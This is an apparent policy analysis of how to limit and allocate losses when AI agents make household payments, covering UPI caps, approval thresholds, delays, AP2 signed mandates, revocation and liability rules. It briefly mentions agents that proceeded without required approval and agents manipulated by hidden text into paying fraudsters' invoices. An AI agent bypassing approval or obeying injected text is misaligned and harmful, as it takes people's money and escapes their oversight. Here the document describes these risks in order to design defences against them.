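India has set the same rupee caps for all users of its instant payment system, UPI, which the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs. NPCI's *Introduction of "UPI Circle"* (August 2024) let an account holder authorise up to five other people to pay from the account. Under full delegation, the other person completes payments alone, up to ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month. Under partial delegation, the account holder completes each payment with a PIN.

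NPCI extended the system to software and connected devices in October 2025. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025) treats this extension as a foundation for payments by AI agents. The same caps apply, about $53 a payment and $158 a month at the exchange rate of September 2026. Software can pay only merchants in India, so an agent could not send money to a private individual. The bank must check the identifiers of both the device and the user before debiting the account.

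The caps apply to each device or program. With five of them at ₹15,000 each, the monthly bound is ₹75,000, or about $790.

NPCI planned to go further with the Unified Agentic Protocol, which would register and verify AI agents across UPI. The launch was planned for a conference in Mumbai on 10 September 2026. According to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), NPCI told the industry the night before that it was putting the launch on hold because the protocol still needed clearance from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. People close to the project said the remaining work was on user protection and liability when agents go wrong, and would take a few months.

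### Human approval above a threshold

The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), issued on 21 April, covers recurring payments that a customer approves in advance by card, UPI or prepaid wallet. The customer authenticates when setting up the mandate, and later payments of up to ₹15,000 go through without another check. Larger payments require the customer to authenticate again, though the threshold is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills. The bank or card issuer enforces the check, so the payee cannot skip it.

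Holders of Robinhood's agentic credit card can require approval for every purchase or only for purchases above an amount they choose, according to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* (2026).

In the loss formula, an approval threshold acts as the per-payment cap on payments the household does not review. A $200 threshold would let an agent send any number of $199 payments without approval, so a monthly cap is needed too.

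Approval fails if the agent can proceed without it, as agents in *Bank-World* sometimes did, or if the person approves without reading. Meta's executives have a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, but they are probably right that people who are asked to approve everything stop looking. A household whose agent makes 30 payments a month might see 30 prompts if every payment needs approval. If only payments above a set amount need it, the household might see two, for the rent and the electricity, and would be more likely to check them properly.

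If the agent writes the description on the screen, a manipulated agent may present a fraudster's invoice as an ordinary repair bill. A bank's own screen can show the name on the receiving account and whether the household has paid that account before.

### Delays for new payees

A delay reduces n, the number of payments an agent can make before someone steps in. It is useful only if the household learns about the payment during the wait, because otherwise the fraudster still gets the $1,500 a day later.

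The Indian rules on recurring payments combine notice with a delay. At least 24 hours before each debit, the issuer must send the customer the merchant's name, the amount and the date, and the customer can cancel that one payment or the whole mandate. The household in the mistake case would have a day to notice the $2,400 payment to the electricity company. UPI Circle instead limits spending to ₹5,000 in the first 24 hours after the account holder links a new person or program. This protects against a delegation that a criminal has just set up, but not against a payment to a new payee a month later.

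Notices of delayed payments should go to a person through a channel that the agent does not manage. If the agent reads the household's email and files bank notices as routine, the delay achieves nothing. Delays also hold up urgent payments to a new plumber or landlord, so households will want a way to release a payment early, and phone scammers will ask them to use it.

### Separate funded accounts

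Giving the agent a separate account reduces the balance it can reach. This limit is harder to get around than most because it does not depend on anyone recognising a bad payment.

Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May. Agents can trade only from a separate funded account, and they shop with a virtual card that has its own number and a spending limit only the customer controls. By default, they cannot see the main card number or other Robinhood account information. Customers get a notification of every trade and can delete the card at any time.

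Robinhood first described approvals as optional for card purchases and said agents would preview trades "when appropriate". Its *Put institutional power to work* now describes approval of each trade as on by default.

The design limits how much an agent can lose, but the agent can still lose that entire amount. Robinhood warns that an agent may misread instructions and act too fast for the customer to stop it. If a transaction looks wrong, Robinhood's support staff can review what the customer asked for and what the agent did. Trading shares puts the whole deposit at risk in a way that paying bills does not.

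The household could move $1,700 a month for bills into a second account and give the agent access only to that account. This offers less protection if the second account has an overdraft or refills automatically from the first, because the agent can then spend more than the balance. It offers none if the household later gives the agent its main bank password.

India's Reserve Pay lets customers set aside, or block, money without a second account, and a merchant can draw on it several times. PaymentsJournal reports that many banks limit a block to ₹10,000 (about $105) for up to 90 days. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that NPCI planned to combine Reserve Pay with UPI Circle for small purchases by agents, such as groceries, and might change those limits.

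### Signed mandates and agent tokens

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, attaches the customer's instruction to the purchase in a form that others can check.

Suppose a person asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent drafts an "open" mandate, which states the limits on the purchase but not yet the specific purchase. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists a range of amounts, a total budget, a set of allowed payees and conditions for reusing the mandate as possible limits. A screen that no AI model controls shows the limits to the person, who approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The approval produces a cryptographic signature that makes any later change to the limits detectable. The mandate also names the agent's digital key, so a different agent can't use the mandate.

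When the price falls, the shop signs a checkout listing the goods and the total, and the agent uses its key to sign a "closed" mandate for that exact checkout. The company that holds the person's card details compares the closed mandate with the open one. The shop checks the goods, and its payment processor checks the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to make these comparisons, even at companies that use AI for other work, so text hidden on a web page cannot sway the result. If a limit is unclear, the shop can ask the person to return and approve the purchase directly.

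The card network can also issue a token, a substitute for the card number that works only within a set scope. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the network receiving the mandate and returning a credential limited to the purchase. Mastercard ties tokens to approved agents in its Agent Pay programme, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop recognise a legitimate agent. Recognising an agent does not cap its spending, so a shop could still sell it ten times the intended amount. A token limited to one shop and $100 does set a cap, which also means a thief who steals it gains very little.

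Signed mandates have weak points of their own:

- The agent drafts the limits. A person who signs a $1,000 budget for a $100 errand has given the agent $1,000 of authority.
- To prevent double spending, AP2 forbids an agent to present a mandate again until it has received a rejection of the last attempt. The rule binds the agent, so a faulty one could send the same mandate to two shops at once unless the company holding the card details keeps count.
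- In one version of the protocol, the agent provider signs on the person's behalf with its own key. Thieves who breach the provider and take that key could create mandates that look genuine.

AP2's first version covers payments that the seller collects, such as card payments. Bank transfers are planned for later versions, so for now the protocol offers little protection to a household whose agent sends money straight from the account.

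### Expiry and revocation

Permissions that expire automatically protect people who forget they granted them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandate in its documentation lasts one hour. An hour suits a single purchase better than recurring payments such as electricity bills.

A household may forget an agent well before the agent's permission ends. In the UK standard, the firm and the customer can leave the end date blank, which makes the consent indefinite. No rule cancels a consent that has gone unused for 13 months, and the bank may not withdraw access merely because the firm has stopped using it. Outlook Money's *BHIM rolls out delegated UPI payments with spending caps and long validity* reports that delegation in NPCI's own payment app can last five years.

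Customers can usually revoke an agent's access early. In the UK, they can do this through the payment firm or the bank. Either route stops future payments, though a payment already on its way may still go through. Revoking at the bank is safer if the customer suspects the agent provider. With Robinhood, deleting the virtual card has the same effect. None of these steps stops an agent or a thief who still has the household's password.

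Revocation can also fail because people cannot find out how to do it. In February 2026 the Reserve Bank of India asked NPCI to examine a rise in complaints about wrong automatic debits and recurring mandates that customers struggled to cancel, according to Angel One's *RBI Asks NPCI To Review Rise in UPI Autopay Debit Complaints* (2026). UPI Autopay already required customers to approve these mandates. Two months later, the Reserve Bank's consolidated rules required issuers to let customers withdraw a mandate at any time and to tell them at registration that they could.

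### Logs the customer can read

A log cannot stop a payment. It lowers n if somebody reads it and provides evidence if nobody did in time.

After each recurring payment, the Indian rules require a notice giving the merchant, amount, time and reason for the debit, and explaining how to complain. Account holders can see their UPI Circle delegates' spending in the app and on the bank statement. In the UK, the payment firm must tell the customer that it has started a payment. Robinhood shows customers a live feed of their agents' activity.

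The most useful log records both the person's instruction and the resulting payment. AP2 comes close, because its signed mandates and receipts show the limits a person approved and the purchase that followed. The protocol does not specify how long companies must keep these records or how anyone retrieves them in a dispute. A signed record also shows only what the person approved, so it does not help if the agent misunderstood the request and the person signed without noticing.

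### Mandatory caps or caps the customer chooses

Banks could let each customer set spending caps, or regulators could fix them for everyone. Chris Ward of Truist told American Banker that corporate payment systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money, and that consumer agents would need similar permissions along with limits set by banks. The case for mandatory limits is that many people will never open the settings, and those people are unlikely to be the ones who watch their accounts most closely. Agent providers also have little reason to suggest low caps, since every refused payment makes their product look worse.

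Spending caps can also block legitimate payments. An agent with a $500 cap cannot pay a household's $1,400 rent. India's cap of about $53 for delegated payments would also block the $240 electricity bill, though the cap is less restrictive there because bills and incomes are lower. The Reserve Bank of India set a separate threshold for insurance, mutual funds and card bills, which suggests that one figure did not fit even ordinary household payments. It also ruled that no other limits set by the customer apply to these recurring payments, so a payment above a card's daily limit will still go through unless the mandate has its own maximum. The rule keeps bills from bouncing but makes the customer's general limit less protective than it looks.

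A spending cap that is too low can also make people less safe. If the cap does not cover the rent, some households will give the agent their bank password, which bypasses the caps.

A single cap high enough for the rent also lets a fraudster take the rent money. To cover $1,400 in rent and $240 for electricity, the household would need limits of $1,400 a payment and $1,640 a month. If the hidden text arrives before the rent is due, the fraudster can take $1,500 in two payments, which leaves only $140 of the monthly limit for the rent. Caps by payee prevent this. The household could allow the landlord $1,400 a month, the electricity company $300 and all new payees together $100. The rent would then go through, a fraudster could take at most $100, and the agent could overpay the electricity bill by at most $60.

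Few people will work out a suitable cap for themselves, so the default settings matter. In a well-known 2001 study of pensions, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that when a large US company enrolled new employees automatically, 86% took part, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up. Many also stayed at the low contribution rate the company had chosen. People may treat agent settings differently, but the result suggests that a default cap would protect many people and that a badly chosen one would stay in place.

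The stronger case is for requiring banks to enforce caps while letting customers set most of the amounts. Banks would have to offer caps by payee whenever they give an agent access to an account. New payees would start with a low limit, which the customer could raise for each payee by name. Increases could take effect after a day and reductions immediately, as British gambling rules have long required for deposit limits. The delay would give a customer who is being coached by a scammer some time to reconsider.

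Vulnerable customers gain most from such limits and are also hurt most by a refused payment. Business Today's *BHIM introduces UPI Circle delegation for seniors, young users* (2025) reports that India's BHIM payment app promotes capped delegation partly as support for older people and young adults. There, the account holder sets the cap to limit the delegate. When an older person uses an AI agent, the account holder may be the one who needs protection. A relative could confirm payments above a threshold, much as an account holder does under partial delegation, but that would give the relative power over the money and a view of the spending, and some relatives abuse both. A day's delay is a minor nuisance to a household with $6,000 in its account, but it can mean a night without power for someone buying credit for a prepaid electricity meter, so such payees would have to be exempt from the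 start.

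## Who should bear the loss

Even good spending caps don't prevent some losses, such as a theft with the household's own login. These losses could fall on the customer, the account-holding bank, the agent provider, several of these in a fixed order, or an insurer or common fund. The choice depends mainly on who can prevent a loss most cheaply, who can spread it, who holds the evidence, and whether refunds make customers careless.

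### Prevention, spreading and evidence

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. That party then has a reason to spend $1 on prevention whenever doing so saves more than $1 in losses.

The provider is best placed to prevent losses from an agent's mistakes, because it can write one check that compares each bill with the last few and apply it for every customer, while a household would have to read every payment. It is also best placed to prevent losses from stolen access, because only it can secure its own computers. Responsibility is less clear when someone manipulates the agent, because the provider can test its agent against hidden text, the bank can hold a first payment to a stranger, and the household can cap payments.

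The party best placed to prevent a loss may be unable to spread it. A start-up with 20 employees may control the software completely but be unable to cover the losses from one bad week. A large bank can add those losses to its general expenses, but it doesn't control the agent.

The bank has the payment order, but only the provider has the instruction behind it. If a liability rule depends on facts that only the provider knows, the provider should have to produce them or lose the dispute.

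### What a shared loss costs

These figures are illustrative because the real rate of faulty payments is unknown. Suppose a provider has one million customers, its agent makes one faulty payment a month for every 10,000 of them, and the average loss is $400. That makes 100 faulty payments and $40,000 in losses a month, or 4 cents per customer. If nobody shares the losses, they fall on 100 households. A household that loses $2,400 from a $6,000 balance has lost 40% of it.

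The 4 cents is a reliable budget only if the errors are independent, as when an agent misreads a smudged bill in one house and a foreign date in another. The total would then stay between roughly 80 and 120 faulty payments in about 19 months out of 20.

An update can also give every customer's agent the same flaw. Suppose a new version misreads the decimal point in a common bill format and overpays for one customer in ten. That causes 100,000 faulty payments and costs $40 million in one month, as much as 83 years of ordinary errors. Allowing for such an event, the average monthly cost per customer is

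C = A × (r + q × s)

where A is the average loss, r is the ordinary rate of faulty payments, q is the chance of a common flaw in any month and s is the share of customers it hits. If a common flaw occurs once in ten years, C is $400 × (1/10,000 + 1/120 × 1/10), or about 37 cents.

Customers could easily afford 37 cents a month, but somebody has to have $40 million ready when the flaw causes losses. A provider with only $5 million could pay each affected household $50 of its $400 loss. If investors wanted 10% a year to keep $40 million available, that would add 33 cents, for a total of about 70 cents a month.

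Pooling losses across providers helps less than it would in car insurance, because many providers build on the same few AI models, so their agents can fail at the same time. Fraudsters can also cause many losses at once by emailing the same doctored invoice to a million people. If it fooled 10,000 agents into sending $1,500 each, the loss would be $15 million. A $100 cap on payments to new payees would reduce it to $1 million, so caps do more for whoever insures the system than for any single household.

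### Whether refunds make customers careless

Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else pays for the damage. A household sure of a refund might pick the cheapest agent, set no cap and ignore its statements.

The United States has limited customers' losses from unauthorised payments for half a century, which helps test the worry that such protection makes people careless. Congress capped a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card use at $50 in 1970, and it set the $50 and $500 limits for electronic transfers in 1978. It never raised them for inflation. Because $50 in 1978 was worth about $250 in today's money, the limits have fallen by about four-fifths in real terms, and the card networks have voluntarily cut the customer's share to zero. If customers had become careless enough, cards would have been too expensive to offer. The Consumer Bankers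 Association credits the 1978 law with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to debit cards and electronic transfers. It adds that the card networks went further than the law because they thought customers would otherwise hesitate. The association represents the companies that pay for these refunds, so its account carries some weight.

Fraud on US debit cards grew from about 8 cents per $100 spent in 2011 to more than 17 cents in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve. The legal limits on consumers' liability did not change in those years, so they are a poor explanation for the rise. Shopping was moving online, where stolen card numbers are easier to use.

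Liability also affects how careful banks are. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, compared cash-machine fraud in several countries in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof in effect fell on the customer. Anderson found that banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered waves of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and lost less. The comparison covers only a few countries, which also differed in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that only customers respond to incentives.

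Courts can also distinguish an understandable mistake from indifference. In Singapore, a man sued his bank after losing S$3,456 to a credit card phishing scam. Toh (2026) reports in *Phishing scam victim's bank claim dismissed* that the Small Claims Tribunal said giving card details or a one-time code to a scammer is not gross negligence, but ignoring repeated warnings is. The man had not acted on the bank's alerts, so the tribunal dismissed his claim. The same test would be harsh on a household whose agent read the alerts and filed them away.

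The history of cards is an imperfect guide to agents, partly because a customer can gain from an agent's mistake, while a cardholder gains nothing from a theft. If an agent buys $2,400 of shares instead of $240, a household with a right to a refund could keep the extra shares if the price rises and report an error if it falls. A refund rule for investments would therefore need a short reporting deadline. False claims would also be easier than with cards, since a customer who regrets a purchase could say that the agent had exceeded its instructions. Only a reliable record of the instructions would disprove such a claim.

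### Leaving the loss with the customer

The best argument for customer liability is that the customer made all the choices that created the risk. The customer picked the agent, gave it access, decided how much freedom it had, and enjoys the convenience. If the bank pays, its other customers pay too, including those who would never let software near their accounts. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026), by the British security think tank RUSI, reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, urged customers in October to understand the risk of a "liability transfer".

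The complaint about the cost to other customers is fair in principle, but that cost is small in ordinary months. If 100,000 of a bank's one million customers used agents, losses at the illustrative error rate would be $4,000 a month, or less than half a cent per customer. A flaw that hit one agent user in ten would cost $4 million, or $4 per customer.

Customers cannot tell which model their agent runs on, even though the model can determine whether the agent pays a dishonest seller. They can, however, decide how much discretion to give the agent. RUSI distinguishes between authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and freedom to choose who gets paid. A customer who grants the freedom to choose payees against clear advice can reasonably carry more of the risk, provided the bank or provider offered the narrower option.

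### A refund from the bank, which then recovers the money

A household that has lost $1,500 knows its bank but may not know which company's software failed. The bank has a claims department and a history of the account, and it can pursue a provider for thousands of small losses at once. The Consumer Bankers Association concedes that customers will contact their banks when an agent goes wrong, even after trying the provider and the shop. Participants at its symposium doubted that many consumers could bring small claims against providers themselves. For payments made through licensed payment initiation firms, European law already has the bank refund the customer and then recover the money from the firm if it was at fault.

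Consumer groups argue that banks should keep their existing duties. In August, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) urged House Democrats to reject industry requests for safe harbours or for federal law that overrides state protections, because these shift the cost of misconduct to "the people hurt by it". It also asked them to monitor how consumer law applies to AI agents.

Rust, writing for the Consumer Federation of America, argues that liability makes companies build safer products. In the summer of 2023, while the CFPB was scrutinising Zelle, the network's operator introduced Zelle Risk Insights, a tool that helps banks spot risky accounts. The CFPB later sued over an estimated $870 million in customer losses and then dropped the case. The timing of the tool's introduction fits Rust's argument but doesn't prove it, since the operator also had commercial reasons to reduce fraud. Rust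 also reports that about half of complaints to the CFPB led to money or a correction in 2024, compared with 5% in November 2025 and under 1% by mid-December. Companies may still have been working on the latest complaints, but such a steep fall suggests that many refunds depend on the threat of enforcement.

Banks object that they would be covering losses caused by software they cannot inspect. The Consumer Bankers Association also warns that a faulty agent could generate more disputes than current systems can handle, which is how correlated failure would affect a claims department.

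A bank facing unlimited refunds might also stop too many payments. The National Consumer Law Center's own letter describes this danger. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people for wrongly freezing or closing accounts, largely because of automated fraud detection. A family that loses access to its money for a week may be worse off than if it had lost $400. A rule that makes banks pay first would therefore need deadlines for releasing frozen money.

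The bank's right to recover from the provider matters just as much, because without it the bank bears the loss and the provider has no reason to improve. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes a June meeting where lawyers and industry participants raised a related concern that, if regulators can reach only financial firms, those firms will carry the burden while technology companies remain unregulated.

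### Making the agent provider pay

According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement attorney told a November conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The argument for this is strong because the provider chooses the model, tests it, writes its standing instructions, decides when to update it, and is the only party that can fix a flaw for everyone at once.

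The provider could be liable only when it was careless (fault-based liability) or whenever its agent caused the loss (strict liability). Supporters of a fault-based rule say a company that has tested its agent against every known attack should not pay when a criminal invents a new one. They add that strict liability would raise prices and favour large companies such as Meta over small competitors.

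Supporters of strict liability reply that fault is too hard to prove. No household will hire an expert to show that a model update was careless just to recover $400. A second argument, made by the economist Steven Shavell in 1980, is that a company under a fault rule ignores the harm that remains after it has taken care, so it sells too much of a risky product.

Suppose the illustrative provider, whose customers lose $480,000 a year, can halve those losses with a safeguard costing $200,000. Either rule gives it a reason to do so, because the safeguard prevents $240,000 in losses. Now suppose a newer safeguard would cost $100,000 and prevent another $150,000 in losses, but no other company uses it yet. A court might not consider the provider careless for leaving it out. Only strict liability would make the provider buy it, because without the safeguard it would have to pay the $150,000.

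Regulators can make fault easier to prove by listing the required precautions in advance. In Malaysia, e-wallet companies that fail to apply the central bank's preventive measures must fully compensate scam victims within seven working days (The Star, *Negligent e-wallet providers must compensate scam victims within seven working days*, 2026). A customer or regulator then only has to show that a listed measure was missing. However, the list will always lag behind new kinds of fraud.

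Neither version of provider liability works when a consumer builds an agent alone, because there is no separate provider. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium raised this case. If the agent pays the wrong amount, the household is effectively the provider, and the argument for making it bear the loss is strongest.

### Singapore's order of responsibility

Singapore already uses a fixed order for assigning losses. Its Shared Responsibility Framework grew out of a scam in which about 800 customers of the bank OCBC lost a total of S$13.7 million, an average of about S$17,000 each, according to Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023). The framework took effect on 16 December 2024 through guidelines from the country's central bank (the Monetary Authority of Singapore, or MAS) and its telecoms regulator, according to Baker McKenzie's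 *Singapore* (2024).

Under the framework, a bank or telecom company that fails in its duties pays for the loss, and the bank's duties are considered first. Banks must, for example, notify customers of outgoing payments and impose a 12-hour cooling-off period that blocks high-risk actions when someone activates a new digital security token. If the bank broke one of its duties, it is expected to cover the loss. If it did not, the telecom company has to check whether it met its own duties, such as filtering scam text messages. If both complied, the customer receives nothing under the framework. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Dealing with Digitally Enabled Scams* (2023) explains that banks come first because they are the custodians of consumers' money, while telecom companies only carry the messages.

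The order is easy to follow, and nobody has to calculate percentages of blame. It also rewards companies for doing specific, useful things. But the bank assesses its own compliance, according to *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, a summary of the draft by IMDA, the telecoms regulator. A customer who disagrees can go to Singapore's financial disputes centre.

The framework covers only scams in which someone impersonates a legitimate organisation, the customer enters login details on a fake website, and the scammer uses them to take over the account. JD Supra notes that the proposal left out hacking, malware and payments the customer authorised. MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) reports that 79% of scam cases in the first half of 2025 involved transfers that the victims made or authorised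 themselves. The framework could therefore cover at most about a fifth of cases.

The banks' strongest duty also leaves out ordinary households. Tham (2024) reports that banks must block a suspicious payment or hold it for 24 hours when an account with at least S$50,000 loses more than half its balance within a day. A thief who took $3,000 of a household's $6,000 would not trigger it. The minister conceded that even this limited duty has delayed legitimate payments.

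The framework does not currently cover any of the four cases. If it were adapted to agents, the provider would be first in line to bear the loss, with duties to query unusual amounts, ask about new payees and protect stored logins. The bank would be second, with duties to enforce caps and send alerts to a person. The household would bear any remaining loss, and the result would depend almost entirely on how good the two lists of duties were.

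### Insurance and a common fund

Another way to protect households is to set up financial safeguards before anything goes wrong. In April, researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two start-ups proposed such a system, the Agentic Risk Standard. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the system would hold a provider's fee in escrow until the agent had done its job, and would require the provider to post collateral before handling customers' money. An underwriter could also charge a premium and reimburse the customer if the agent failed. The researchers' best argument is that better models make failure less likely but can't rule it out, while a contract can guarantee a refund.

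The design simplifies claims because the customer does not need to prove fault. It also rewards safety if premiums follow risk. But the researchers acknowledge that the main obstacle is pricing the risk accurately, and insurers seem to agree. Since January, standard policy wording has let US insurers exclude generative AI from cover, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

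A law could require providers to hold insurance or a surety bond, which is a guarantee from another company to pay customers if the provider does not. One participant at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium suggested state licences with bonds, similar to those for money transmitters. Others pointed out that getting such licences nationwide can cost more than $1 million and take two years, which would keep out many small companies.

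A common fund would collect a levy from all providers and pay customers when a provider could not. It would suit the correlated failures that private insurers fear most, especially if it could borrow from the government after a disaster, as the US deposit insurance fund can. But a flat levy would make careful providers subsidise careless ones, and setting levies by risk would require data that insurers lack.

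### What banks and lawmakers asked for in 2026

The associations were more cautious in their public requests than their members were in their contracts. The Consumer Bankers Association thought new laws were unlikely and perhaps unnecessary. It preferred private rules, like those of the card networks, that would bind banks, shops and developers. Its symposium also discussed certifying agents and banning kickbacks, which US law prohibits for many services in home buying. In September, a coalition of global banks said that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

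Lawmakers mostly asked questions. When Representative Foster raised agents' payments in June, the Bank Policy Institute's witness answered by asking who counts as the consumer when an agent makes a payment it was not authorised to make, according to Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Bank Policy Institute* (2026). Two days later, the acting head of New York's financial regulator said her agency was working out how its existing protections apply, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York's Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. In Britain, participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable expected new payments legislation to address agents, with guidance from the FCA.

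Agent providers have said less publicly about refunds, so the best evidence of their position is their contracts, which commonly disclaim or cap liability. American Express is an exception among payment companies because it plans to extend its card protections to agents' purchases.

### The four cases under each rule

The table shows who would ultimately bear each loss if an outside agent used the household's login. The entries apply if the electricity company refunds nothing, the household reports promptly and the provider can pay.

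| Rule | Mistake: $2,160 | Manipulation: $1,500 | Stolen access: $3,000 | Conflict: $80 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer bears the loss | Household | Household | Household | Household |
| Bank refunds, then recovers | Provider, through the bank | Provider if the bank can show it was at fault, otherwise bank | Provider, through the bank | Household, because no payment went wrong |
| Provider, strict liability | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider only if the rule covers lost interest |
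| Provider, fault-based liability | Provider if a reasonable check would have caught it, otherwise household | Provider if its defences were poor, otherwise household | Provider if its security was poor, otherwise household | Provider if it steered the household for commission |
| Singapore's framework today | Household | Household | Household | Household |
| Same order, with the provider first | Provider if it did not query the amount, then bank if it ignored a cap, otherwise household | Provider if it did not ask about the payee, then bank if it sent no alert, otherwise household | Provider if it broke its security duties, then bank if it sent no alert, otherwise household | Household |
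| Insurance or common fund | Insurer or fund | Insurer or fund | Insurer or fund | Household, because steering for commission is not an accident |

Most of these rules deal with payments that went wrong, so they do not fit the conflict-of-interest case. A duty of loyalty or a ban on commissions would address that case directly.

Some of the rules can also be combined. A bank could refund the household within days and recover the money from a strictly liable provider, whose insurer would cover the cost. The household would then have one company to call, and the provider would still have a reason to prevent errors.

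### The facts on which the sides part

Banks and consumer groups disagree partly about how much control customers have. It would be much fairer to hold households responsible for their choices if they could compare agents' error rates and set caps that banks enforced. US households can do little of either today.

Another disagreement is about what a bank can see. A bank that receives only a login has a good case against bearing the final loss. If it also received a signed mandate with a $300 limit, allowing a $2,400 payment would be as much the bank's error as the provider's.

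The case for strict provider liability depends on whether providers can pay. Meta could absorb $40 million in losses from a flaw, but a start-up would need insurance that may not be available. The size of the risk depends on how often many agents fail at once, which ordinary error rates do not measure. Regulators could measure this by requiring banks and providers to report disputed agent payments by date, provider and model version.
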